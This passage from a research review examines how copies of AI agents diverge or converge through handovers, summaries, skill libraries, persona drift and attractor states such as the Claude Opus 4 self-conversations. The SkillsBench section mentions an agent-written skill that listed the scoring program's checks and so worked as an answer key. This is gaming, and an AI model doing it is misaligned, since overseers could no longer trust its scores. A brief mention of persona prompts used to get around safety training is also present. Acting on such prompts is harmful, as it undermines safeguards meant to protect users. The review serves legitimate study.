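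They measured habits such as the length of search queries and how often the model mentioned the budget in its reasoning. They calculated change with the same formula as the donor-likeness index. They also tested two ways of editing the history at the handover. Pruning removed the first model's reasoning but kept its actions and their results, while summarizing replaced each earlier task's record with a short account of the work. The table shows the results for the shopping tasks when Qwen3.5-27B took over from the much weaker Qwen3.5-4B.

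| Habit | 4B alone | 27B alone | Index, raw history | Index, pruned | Index, summarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per query | 3.8 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Queries that copy a product description | 7% | 39% | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Sessions that repeat a query exactly | 8% | 48% | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Reasoning steps that mention the budget | 46% | 60% | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

With the raw history, the larger model took on most of the smaller model's habits. When the smaller model took over from the larger one, its queries became almost as long as the larger model's (an index of 0.94). The effect of pruning suggests that models imitate what they can see. The short queries were still in the pruned history and continued to have a large effect, while mentions of the budget were mostly in the deleted reasoning and had much less effect. Exact repetition doesn't fit this explanation,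 since repeated queries, or their absence, would also be visible in the actions.

Summaries weakened most of these effects. When the smaller model received a summary of the larger one's shopping history, its queries were slightly shorter than usual (an index of −0.17). Some of the change may come simply from reading a summary, because both baselines used raw histories. In the web search tasks, both models searched much more often after a summary than either did with its own history, so they can't have been imitating each other. Having each model continue from a summary of its own work would separate the effect of reading a summary from imitation.

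#### Better and worse scores

Whether a summary helped depended on which model had written the history. These scores are the percentage of remaining tasks the second model completed, averaged over shopping, travel planning and web search.

| Handover | Second model's own history | Raw history | Pruned | Summarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | 43.3 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 49.8 | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
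| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B | 12.2 | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Qwen3.5-4B | 12.2 | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

The weaker model's raw history lowered the stronger models' scores, and summarizing that history recovered part of the loss. A stronger model's raw history more than doubled the weaker model's score, but most of the gain disappeared when the researchers pruned or summarized the history. In shopping, Qwen3.5-4B scored 12.9 alone, 47.5 with the raw history of a larger model in its family, and 10.7 with a summary of that history.

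Habits may not explain all of this, because a stronger model also leaves behind better purchases, and later products have to be compatible with them. To check, Choi and colleagues compared only runs in which both histories had the same successes and failures. The effects became smaller but mostly remained. In shopping, Qwen3.5-4B still gained 23.5 points from the larger model's history, and Qwen3.5-27B still lost 14.5 points when it took over from the smaller model. Even these matched histories can differ in their purchases and the information they contain, which could account for part of the remaining effect.

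Early history seems to matter even after several handovers. In one experiment, the two Qwen models alternated over four blocks of shopping tasks, and the researchers scored the last three. When the larger model went first, the score was 45.6, although that model handled only one of the scored blocks. When the smaller model went first, the larger one handled two of them, but the score was only 23.5. This looks like path dependence, although early purchases also limit what an agent can successfully buy later.

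These swaps were between different models, and most of the habits presumably came from the first model's weights. The results show that a habit can survive in text and affect a model that would not normally have it, but not that two copies of one model would develop such different habits from their experiences alone. Choi and colleagues ran each condition only once and averaged the habits over all the remaining tasks, so it is unclear how quickly an inherited habit fades.

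### How much survives a summary

Many agents summarize their histories whenever the context fills up, so copies are partially reset in ordinary use. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, measured how this changes an agent's next action. Their agents ran on MiniMax-M3 and used simulated phone and computer applications. At each decision, they sampled 24 possible next actions from the model for each version of its history. They compared each set with the actions the model chose when it could read its full history, using a measure that is 0 if the actions have the same probabilities and 1 if the two sets have no actions in common.

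In every shortened version, a summary covered the older events. The difference from the full history was 0.149 when recent events were kept word for word, 0.233 when they were summarized too, and 0.289 when they were left out. Summarizing the recent events therefore preserved roughly 40 percent of the effect of keeping them word for word (0.056 out of 0.140). The model could still look up the facts in the applications, so lost information probably explains only part of the missing effect.

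When an agent summarizes its history, it seems to lose instructions about how to work more easily than facts about the task. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) identified 269 constraints that users had given in 44 real sessions before the agent summarized its history. The summaries lost 6.2 percent of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9 percent of the instructions about how to work. An agent can often recover a requirement by looking at what it has already built, but it usually can't recover an instruction about its own conduct that way. Later summaries also build on earlier ones, so a lost instruction tends to stay lost. A returns agent might therefore remember for months that a courier loses parcels, but soon forget an instruction to ask customers politely.

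The same kind of summary can affect some agents much more than others. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) sorted data-analysis agents by how they usually worked. Summarizing hardly changed how the most thorough agents worked, but among those that tended to stop early, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11 to 23 percent.

Summaries can also add new differences between copies. Min and colleagues ran each task twice and found that the number of tasks the agent solved in only one run rose as they tightened the limit on the length of its history. At three of the four limits, dropping the oldest events and keeping the latest ones word for word worked at least as well as summarizing. Summaries did much better only at the tightest limit, where the success rate was 72.8 percent with summaries and 42.2 percent when the oldest events were dropped. Copies that summarize their histories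 may therefore lose some of the habits that set them apart but also behave less consistently from one run to the next.

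## Skill libraries and other stored know-how

The tower-building agent built fewer towers after researchers erased one technique from its notes. A skill library can hold many such techniques, so copies that build different libraries could become good at different jobs.

### The loop that fills a library

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an influential early system of this kind. Their agent played Minecraft with GPT-4, and it repeated the same cycle throughout the game:

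1. GPT-4 proposes a task, after reading what the agent owns, what is nearby and which tasks it has completed or failed.
2. The harness retrieves the five saved programs whose descriptions best match a rough plan for the task.
3. GPT-4 writes a new program, which can call the saved ones, and the harness runs it.
4. A second GPT-4 agent judges whether the task is complete and suggests corrections if it isn't. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
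5. The harness saves a successful program under a description of what it does.

Here the agent revises a program before it enters the library. Later systems also edit or delete what they have saved.

The library helped most with difficult tasks. The agent made wooden and stone tools about equally fast with or without it, but iron tools took 21 rounds of prompting with the library and 29 without. One of the three runs with the library reached diamond tools, and none of the three without it did. Three runs per version are too few to measure these effects precisely.

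Wang and colleagues also tested whether another agent could use the library. They started agents in a new world with no possessions and gave them three attempts at each of four unfamiliar tasks, such as crafting a compass. AutoGPT, a simpler agent that also used GPT-4 to plan, failed all twelve attempts without the library and succeeded in four with it. Wang and colleagues conclude that other agents can use the library as it is. However, Voyager succeeded in eleven of the twelve attempts even without its library, so most of its advantage over AutoGPT came from the rest of its loop. For Voyager, the library mainly saved time, reducing the average number of rounds per task from 26–36 to 18–21.

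### How early success could make a specialist

Suppose each new copy of the agent on the returns desk resolves 40 percent of courier complaints and 40 percent of damage claims. After its first success with either kind of case, it saves a script that raises its success rate for that kind to 80 percent. If one copy happens to succeed first with a courier complaint and another with a damage claim, each becomes twice as likely to resolve the kind of case it has a script for as the other kind.

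This difference won't last if the shop hands out cases at random. A copy has a 0.6⁵, or 8 percent, chance of failing five cases of one kind in a row, so after five cases of each kind about 85 percent of copies will have both scripts. The copies stay specialists only if their scripts also affect which cases they get. A manager might send each case to the copy with the better record for it. The courier expert then stops getting damage claims, so it never writes a script for them.

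Voyager's design discourages this kind of specialization. Its instructions for choosing tasks include the goal "to discover as many diverse things as possible", which directs the agent toward areas where it has no tools yet. Whether a library makes an agent specialize therefore depends partly on who chooses its tasks and what they want from them.

### Lessons that raise the average

More recent systems often store advice in words. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a model judges after each task whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. It then writes several lessons, turning successes into strategies and failures into warnings. The harness stores these lessons and adds the most relevant ones to the agent's instructions for the next task.

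On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the lessons raised the success rate from 40.5 to 48.8 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7 to 53.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7 to 46.3 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Learning from failures as well as successes helped on the shopping tasks, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.0 percent with no memory, 46.5 with lessons from successes only, and 49.7 with lessons from both.

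The gains in software repair were smaller, at 4.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bjarnason and colleagues' agents' scores typically varied by about 1.5 points from run to run on the same benchmark, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. If Ouyang and colleagues ran each version only once, the 3.4-point gain could be due to chance.

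Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, had agents maintain a longer playbook. The same model attempts the task, draws lessons from the result, and turns those lessons into short entries. Ordinary code adds the entries to the playbook and removes duplicates. Each entry has a count of how often it helped or misled the agent, which guides later corrections. On AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps such as email, the average score with DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 42.4 to 56.1 when the agent started with an empty playbook and learned as it went. It reached 59.5 when the agent had already practiced on training tasks.

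Zhang and colleagues use small entries because an agent that rewrites its whole playbook can suddenly lose most of it. They observed this in an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet. At one step its notes contained 18,282 tokens and its accuracy was 66.7 percent. At the next, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent it scored without notes. A specialist agent that lost its notes this way would be much like a new copy again.

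Both studies measure average improvement, not divergence between copies. Every copy could improve from 40 to 49 percent on the same tasks without the copies becoming any less alike. Zhang and colleagues gave every method the same tasks in the same shuffled order, which makes the comparison between methods fair but removes the differences in experience that might have produced specialists. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, distinguishes between getting better at one task by retrying it, carrying lessons over to other tasks, and continuing to acquire skills. It warns against ranking results on these as if they measured a single effect of memory.

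### Skills from people and skills from agents

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies of how much a good library can help. It tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks in fields such as finance, science and cybersecurity. People had prepared skills for each task, consisting of written instructions and sometimes scripts or reference material. The skills covered a class of problems and could not contain the answer to the task.

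These skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. This suggests that two copies, one with good skills and one with none, could differ by roughly 16.6 percentage points on average. The gap could be far larger on some tasks, such as one on detecting network intrusions, where the success rate rose from zero to 81.5 percent.

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills. In one session, an agent read the task and wrote skills for it, but was told not to solve it directly. In a second session, a fresh agent attempted the task with only those skills. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

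| Agent | No skills | Its own skills | Skills from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

This is consistent with the gains from ReasoningBank, whose lessons come from tasks the agent has already attempted. The agents in SkillsBench wrote their skills before making a full attempt at the task. Their poor results are evidence against writing procedures before gaining experience, but they are weak evidence about procedures that an agent saves after a success.

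The reasons for the loss are also unclear. Li and colleagues examined 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, and in 10 of them the agent never opened the skills. Unopened files can't easily explain why agents did worse than with no skills, so something else about the setup may have lowered their scores. With Claude Code, the agent sometimes used up the run writing the skills before it had produced a solution.

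When an agent did read its skills, it could follow a wrong one without checking it. For a task about a 3D scan, an agent wrote in a skill that the coordinates were in millimeters, and its answers were wrong by a factor of a thousand. Li and colleagues note that the benchmark's maintainers later changed the scoring to accept this interpretation too, so it is a better example of an agent trusting its notes than of a clear mistake. The self-written skill with the best result listed the exact faults in the web page and the items that the scoring program would check, which made it an answer key for that one task.

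In an earlier version of SkillsBench, described in *SoK* (2026), self-written skills lowered the average by only 1.3 points. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) explains that the benchmark's tasks changed between versions, so the two losses are not directly comparable, but self-written skills did not raise the average in either version.

#### When the model already knows what to do

Skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how well a model's training already covers each field. Two copies with different libraries of standard programming advice might therefore perform almost identically.

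A skill can also replace a better method the model would have used by default. Thirteen of the 87 tasks had lower success rates with the prepared skills than without them. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or only four runs out of 54, so some of these drops could be chance. But when Li and colleagues compared individual runs, they found skills that prescribed needlessly elaborate methods or tools that the agent couldn't debug. *SoK* reports that the worst drop in the earlier version was 39.3 points, on tasks where the model already did well without help.

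### Agents that copy their own past work

Some agents store complete solutions and retrieve those from the most similar tasks as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three such agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, another planned a car's path, and the third identified attacks on networked devices. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

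An agent that follows its experience will repeat its mistakes as well as its successes. The researchers started each agent with the same set of stored solutions and varied only the rule for adding new ones. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| New solutions stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| All | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
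| Those that an automatic check approved | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Those that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing new. A wrong solution becomes an example for the next similar task, and if the agent copies it and stores the result, the memory contains two wrong examples. This resembles the urn model of the returns desk, with mistakes in place of roles. Two copies of an agent could diverge for the same reason if one happened to get an early case right and the other got it wrong. But the published comparison is between storage rules, so it doesn't show how far two copies using the same rule would drift apart.

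Ouyang and colleagues found their system less sensitive to bad judgments. Their automatic judge was right only 72.7 percent of the time on the shopping tasks, and simulated judges with accuracies between 70 and 90 percent led to similar success rates. Perhaps an agent can ignore general advice more easily than a worked example that looks just like its current task.

A correct stored solution can also fail when it looks relevant to a new task but doesn't help with it. Xiong and colleagues removed solutions that had repeatedly led to poor results. With a reliable check, this raised the health-records agent's accuracy from 38.89 to 42.65 percent and reduced its memory from 1,012 solutions to 784. The same procedure lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.67 to 53.08 percent with the automatic check, presumably because it deleted good solutions.

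Zhang and colleagues' playbooks similarly depended on feedback. In a test of labeling items in financial documents, a playbook raised accuracy from 70.7 to 76.7 percent when the system could see the correct answers after each attempt, but lowered it to 67.3 percent when it could not. A returns agent would probably face this problem too, because it can see at once whether a script runs but may never learn whether a customer it refused was honest.

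### One library for every copy

If all copies on the returns desk share one library, the others can use any script that one of them saves. Early successes then improve the whole group without making its members different from one another. The copies might still retrieve different skills, but only because their current tasks or other notes differ.

Ouyang and colleagues had an agent attempt the same task five times with the same stored lessons, so the attempts differed only by chance. The system then compared the attempts and wrote lessons from their differences. On WebArena, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 48.8 to 51.8 percent, measured on a single attempt per task. The chance differences were useful because the system pooled the results of the attempts. The extra attempts also required more computation.

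Pooling skills can also cause problems. *Learning by Doing* (2026), a paper about a commercial skill system from the company Zep, cites a survey that found retrieval gets worse as an unorganized library grows. In SkillsBench, scores rose by 18 to 19 points on tasks with up to three skills, but by only 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. The tasks were different, so the number of skills may not be the cause, but Li and colleagues suggest that the extra material distracts the agent or gives it conflicting guidance.

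### A test for specialists

To find out whether skill libraries turn copies into specialists, an experimenter would give the copies different task histories and then test every copy on every kind of task. A search of recent papers found no such experiment, though one may exist.

Several studies address part of this question. The agent in *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) works through a series of tasks and can reuse skills from earlier ones, but the study has only one history. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses 382 workplace tasks from six professional roles and tests skills both in the role they came from and in others. Some skills became so specialized to one role that they were less effective in others. That is to be expected of specialized skills, but the finding concerns moving skills between roles, not whether copies of an agent grow apart.

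Xiong and colleagues grouped similar tasks together into three sets and gave their agents one set after another. The agents generally performed about as well as when the tasks came in mixed order. But the researchers measured success as the agents went along, so the result doesn't show whether an agent was still good at the first set after finishing the third.

To run the full test, researchers could give copy A 200 courier complaints and copy B 200 damage claims, and let each save its own skills. They would then freeze both libraries and test each copy on new cases of both kinds. Finally, they would swap the libraries, leave everything else unchanged, and test the copies again. The scores below are invented and show the percentage of cases each copy resolves.

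| Copy and library | Courier complaints | Damage claims |
|---|---|---|
| New copy, empty library | 60 | 60 |
| A with its own library | 85 | 60 |
| B with its own library | 60 | 85 |
| A with B's library | 65 | 80 |
| B with A's library | 80 | 65 |

A specialization score can summarize the pattern. If A_c and A_d are A's scores on courier complaints and damage claims, and B_c and B_d are B's, then

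S = [(A_c − A_d) − (B_c − B_d)] / 2

Before the swap, S is 25. It would be 0 if both copies had improved equally on everything, or if A had simply become better than B at both jobs. Testing only A on courier complaints couldn't distinguish these cases, because A would score well in all of them.

After the swap, S is −15. If L is the part of S that moves with the library and M is the part that stays with the copy, then L + M = 25 before the swap and M − L = −15 after it, so L is 20 and M is 5. The library accounts for most of the specialization, and the rest comes from whatever the researchers left in place, such as personal notes or conversation history. If they swapped those too, M would be zero apart from chance, because the copies have the same weights.

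If each score came from 100 test cases, the standard error of M would be about 3 points, so an M of 5 could easily be chance. Using 1,000 cases would reduce the error to about 1 point. The researchers would also need many pairs of copies, because a result from one pair would reflect only what happened to be in those two libraries.

This design would show that different work can produce different specialists. To test whether chance alone can, the researchers could give both copies the same mix of cases at first and let their early results decide which cases each gets later. If A ended up handling couriers in some pairs and B did in others, and S was large in most pairs, the feedback between success and assignment would have created the specialists.

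### Durable but easy to copy

A skill library lasts longer than many other differences between copies. Its files are stored outside the conversation, so a context reset doesn't remove them, and a saved script works the same way after a thousand other tasks. Voyager still benefited from its library after Wang and colleagues cleared its inventory and moved it to a new world. A copy with a good library could therefore remain a specialist for years.

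Skill files can be transferred to another copy of an agent in a few seconds. A script can be passed on without training, unlike a skill built into the weights, and it usually contains little of one agent's history, unlike a personal memory. Sharing is already common. Li and colleagues counted about two million skills in public repositories, marketplaces and partner collections, though they removed duplicates only within each source.

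Stored skills transfer less well between different systems. With the same prepared skills, Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but only 11.1 in OpenHands, another harness. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that stored know-how loses some value when moved from a strong model to a weak one. Even so, *Odyssey* (2024) reports that much smaller models with a ready-made Minecraft library performed about as well as Voyager did with GPT-4. Copies on one desk have the same model and usually the same harness, so skills should transfer between them with almost no loss.

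Specialization through a library therefore lasts only as long as the libraries stay separate. If a company noticed that one copy handled courier complaints unusually well, it would have reason to give that copy's scripts to all the others. It might still keep the libraries separate if the scripts contained private customer data, or if a combined library became so large that copies often retrieved the wrong skill.

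## Long interactions in which copies become more alike

Copies that share a skill library become alike because they read the same files. Copies with separate memories can also become alike if the model or the conversation keeps pushing them toward the same behavior. For example, one copy on the returns desk might start out curt and another chatty, but after a month of messaging each other, both might write in the same style.

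The copies may have become more alike because both returned to their default, the helpful-assistant manner that developers train most chat models to have. Or they may have drifted into an attractor state, a pattern that many runs reach from different starting points and that can look nothing like the default. They may also have imitated each other, since each reads what the other writes.

A single pair of copies can't settle the question, but many pairs can:

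| Process | Where one pair ends up | Where other pairs on the same model end up |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the default | Close to how a fresh copy behaves | In the same place |
| Attractor state | In a pattern that a fresh copy rarely shows | In the same place, or in one of a few |
| Imitation | Close to each other | In different places, depending on early messages |

A simple model shows why the number of pairs matters. Suppose that on every turn each copy moves a fraction a of the way toward some fixed style and a fraction b of the way toward its partner. Each turn then multiplies the gap between the copies by 1 − a − 2b, and the gap between their average and the fixed style by 1 − a. After 20 turns, the gap between the copies shrinks by 88 percent with a = 0.1 and b = 0, and by the same amount with a = 0 and b = 0.05. But in the second case their average has not moved, so a pair that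 began formal would still differ from a pair that began casual.

### Personas that fade and personas that last

A persona prompt makes up less and less of the context as a conversation grows. A 200-token prompt fills half of a 400-token context but only 1 percent of a 20,000-token one. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how model components called attention heads compare the current position with every earlier one and draw information from those that match. The model can still give the prompt's tokens extra weight, so the prompt's influence need not shrink as fast as its share of the context.

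Differences between copies do seem to shrink over long interactions. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds, or gradually stopped following their users' constraints and went back to their default responses. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), researchers gave three models a sarcastic or a cold persona for 100 turns. The sarcastic persona became much milder on DeepSeek and GPT, whose scores for negative emotion fell by 2.8 and 2.9 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash changed least. The cold persona became warmer on all three models. A persona can weaken without becoming more like the model's default behavior, but when the researchers compared each run with the same model's default over the same turns, they found that the cold persona moved toward it on every model.

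Other personas stay stable through long interactions. In *ANIMASK* (2026), six models played characters in simulated story worlds, and researchers interviewed the characters at checkpoints to score how well their answers matched their written traits. The models averaged between 93 and 96 points out of 100, and each ended within five points of where it started. The high averages are less impressive than they look, because GPT still averaged 79 when the researchers removed the character's description. Without the description, however, its score fell by thirteen points over the run.

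The story characters may have lasted because the other characters kept treating them as themselves, whereas a sarcastic assistant has to act against its training on every turn. Scoring methods could also explain some of the disagreement. In one part of Fraile Navarro's experiment with the assistant called Paul, coders judged 17 replies from agents that still had their persona prompt. The number counted as the persona ranged from 6 to 17 depending on the coder, because the agents typically claimed the persona while also mentioning the underlying model.

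### Locating the default inside a model

Researchers can also look for the default in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and had the model answer the same 240 questions under every prompt.
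2. Another model removed the answers that did not express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers.
3. They averaged the activations in the same way for answers that the model gave as its ordinary self.
4. They subtracted the average of the roles from the average of the ordinary answers. The resulting direction is the Assistant Axis.

A statistical search for the direction along which the roles differed most found nearly the same axis, with evaluators and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The order of the roles was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models more readily claimed to be someone else. Qwen, for example, was told to act as an economist and claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With a stronger push, Llama and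 Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose.

#### What moves a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when a user talked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness.

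Where an answer fell on the axis depended mainly on the content of the user's latest message, which explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation. The same content explained only 10 percent of the variation in how far the answer had moved from the previous one. So a copy that had drifted during a conversation about its inner life would probably return to normal when a customer asked about a parcel. But when two copies that have both drifted talk to each other, neither receives a message that would bring it back to normal.

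#### Holding a model near its default

To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for how assistant-like the activations may be, a method they call activation capping. If h is the model's activation, v the axis and τ the minimum, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activation extends along the axis. If v has length 1 and the minimum is 5, an activation at 3 moves to 5, and one at 7 stays at 7. The researchers applied the rule in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

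Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on prompts that use a persona to get around a model's safety training, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The researchers picked the best of many settings using these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

A company that wants its copies to stay alike could use capping instead of erasing their memories. But capping would act on only one direction, so two equally assistant-like copies could still disagree about couriers because one has a note about lost parcels and the other doesn't.

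### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

The best-known attractor state appeared in conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described these conversations in the system card it published with the model in May 2025. Anthropic's researchers connected the copies with minimal prompts, such as "You have complete freedom", and analyzed 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They went on to thank each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or empty messages that stood for silence. Some of the most frequent words were:

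| Word | Average uses per conversation | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| consciousness | 95.7 | 100% |
| dance | 60.0 | 99% |
| eternal | 53.8 | 99.5% |
| love | 52.8 | 95% |
| universe | 37.6 | 99% |

"Consciousness" therefore appeared about three times per turn. However, a single conversation can skew these averages. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but 2,725 of the 3,000 uses came from one conversation.

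An attractor state fits these 200 endings much better than the other two processes do. Imitation alone would have sent different pairs toward different subjects, and a return to the default would have left them sounding like assistants. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* (2025), one of the experimenters recalls that basically all the conversations followed the same course, differing in flavor and in exactly where they ended. The starting points were not very different, though. If someone connects two AI systems and tells them to talk about anything, the setting suggests AI as a subject.

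The copies also had to keep talking. When they could end the conversation, they ended it after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically hadn't reached the spiritual stage.

Anthropic says it did not train the model to do this. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) compares the conversations to a game in which an image model repeatedly redraws its own picture until it becomes a caricature. On this view, each copy slightly strengthens whatever tendency it finds in its partner's message. If every reply made the tendency 10 percent stronger, thirty replies would make it about 17 times as strong.

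Lu and colleagues' results make this more plausible. In their experiments, talking about a model's own awareness moved it away from the assistant end of the axis, and a strong push in that direction produced mystical prose in two models. But they didn't study Claude, so it remains a guess that its activations moved the same way.

### Later versions and other models

Newer versions of Claude seem to talk more about other subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar test of seven Claude models, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. Consciousness was the most common main topic for Sonnet 4, in about 72 percent of conversations. For Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself, in about 50 percent. For Opus 4.6 it was "performativity", in about 46 percent, which presumably means the question of whether the copies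 were only performing.

Consciousness was also the most common topic for Opus 4, but in only about 35 percent of conversations. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because a conversation can touch on consciousness without having it as its main topic, and the researchers may have worded the opening instruction differently. The size of the effect does seem to depend on how researchers sort the conversations.

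An attractor state is therefore specific to a particular set of weights. Copies of one version may share it, while the same company's next version has a different one.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) tested models from several companies. Pairs of agents debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one agent in favor and one against. The researchers converted the messages to embeddings with Sentence-BERT, as Takata and colleagues did, then subtracted the average for the topic. When both debaters were copies of one model, the conversations began in a shared region of the embedding space and then separated by model. The same happened when the agents had no assigned side. When the researchers repeated selected debates three times, the repeats ended in similar regions.

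One of the measures behind this result is weaker than it looks. Ko and Geiping's separation score divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbor by the spread of the model's own endpoints. They take a value above 1 as a sign of separation, and the models scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But if W_A and W_B are the spreads of the two sets and g is the distance between their centers, the average squared distance always equals W_A + W_B + g². The score is therefore

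1 + W_B/W_A + g²/W_A

This score is always at least 1, even if the two sets overlap completely. If they overlapped completely and had equal spreads, it would be 2, and four of the eight models scored below that. Those models' sets may still be separate, since the score also falls when the neighbor has the smaller spread, but the score cannot establish that they are.

Differences in how the models debated are better evidence. Another language model rated each message from 0 to 1 on several traits. Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than the others, averaging 0.331 against 0.116 for Qwen 3.5. Copies of Nemotron readily agreed with each other (0.837), while copies of Grok 4.1 rarely did (0.123).

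None of these models' conversations ended in anything like spiritual bliss. When copies of a model discussed a topic without assigned sides, they settled at a level of support particular to that model rather than moving further toward an extreme. So small biases don't grow without limit in every long conversation, even between identical copies.

### Agents that read each other

In a conversation between copies of one model, imitation and a shared attractor both make the copies more alike. Ko and Geiping separated these two effects by pairing different models, which have different attractors. Across 17 pairings, the two models ended 23.6 percent closer together on average than when each debated its own copy, so most of the difference between them remained after 20 turns. The effect ranged from 68 percent for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash.

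The researchers measured how far each model moved toward the point where its partner usually ended. The scale is like the donor-likeness index's, with 0 for no movement and 1 for reaching that point. GPT-4.1 nano moved further, averaging 0.67 compared with 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Some of that movement could be chance. If a model's debate with its own copy happens to end unusually far from the partner's region, its next debate will probably end closer, whoever the partner is, and the formula counts that change as the partner's pull. Running several debates between copies on each topic would show how large this effect is.

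The trait ratings suggest that at least some of the imitation was real. Models commented on the conversation more when debating Claude Haiku than when debating their own copies, and several flattered more when their partner did.

Agents may also become alike because they lose track of who wrote what. An agent may start to speak as if it were its partner, which researchers call echoing. The method in *SPASM* (2026) stores the conversation in a neutral form and rewrites it from each agent's point of view before that agent replies. In tests with three models, this greatly reduced persona drift, and human judges found no echoing left. The weights stayed the same, so in such cases the convergence comes partly from the harness and is easy to remove.

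Reading the same text can also make agents alike only briefly. In *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (2026), five agents with different personas held a nine-turn discussion. Their messages became more similar each time a moderator asked them all the same question, and then less similar again. Similarity was highest in turn 3 (0.854) and lowest in turn 9 (0.601).

#### A shared name for something

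Imitation in a larger group can produce a convention. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of agents running on the same model play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't, and each agent remembered only its own recent rounds. No agent could see the whole group's choices, but each group came to use a single name.

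Some names won more often than others, even when agents showed no preference for them at the start. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias. A simplified model, much cruder than their experiment, shows how it can arise. Suppose 24 agents start evenly divided between names A and B. Whenever two agents fail to match, both switch to A with probability q or both switch to B with probability 1 − q. For a group of N agents, the chance that everyone ends up with A is

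1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^(N/2))

When q is 0.5, half the groups settle on A and half on B, but raising q to 0.55 leads 92 percent of groups to settle on A. In a group of 200, the same slight lean would make A almost certain. An experimenter who asked each agent for its first choice would find no preference, because the lean appears only after a failure.

If q is 0.5, the agents within each group become identical in this respect while separate groups stay different. Two returns departments that run on the same model could use different names for the same kind of complaint for years. An experimenter who studied only one department would conclude that copies converge, while one who compared one agent from each department would conclude that they diverge. If q were even slightly above or below 0.5, both departments would probably use the same name, and the convention would look like an attractor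 state that no single agent has.

### Agents with work to do

Aimless conversations between two copies may tell us little about copies on a returns desk, which spend their days with customers. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found that coding requests kept models near their default, and that a model's position depended far more on the latest message than on its previous position. Every new customer would interrupt a spiral before it got far.

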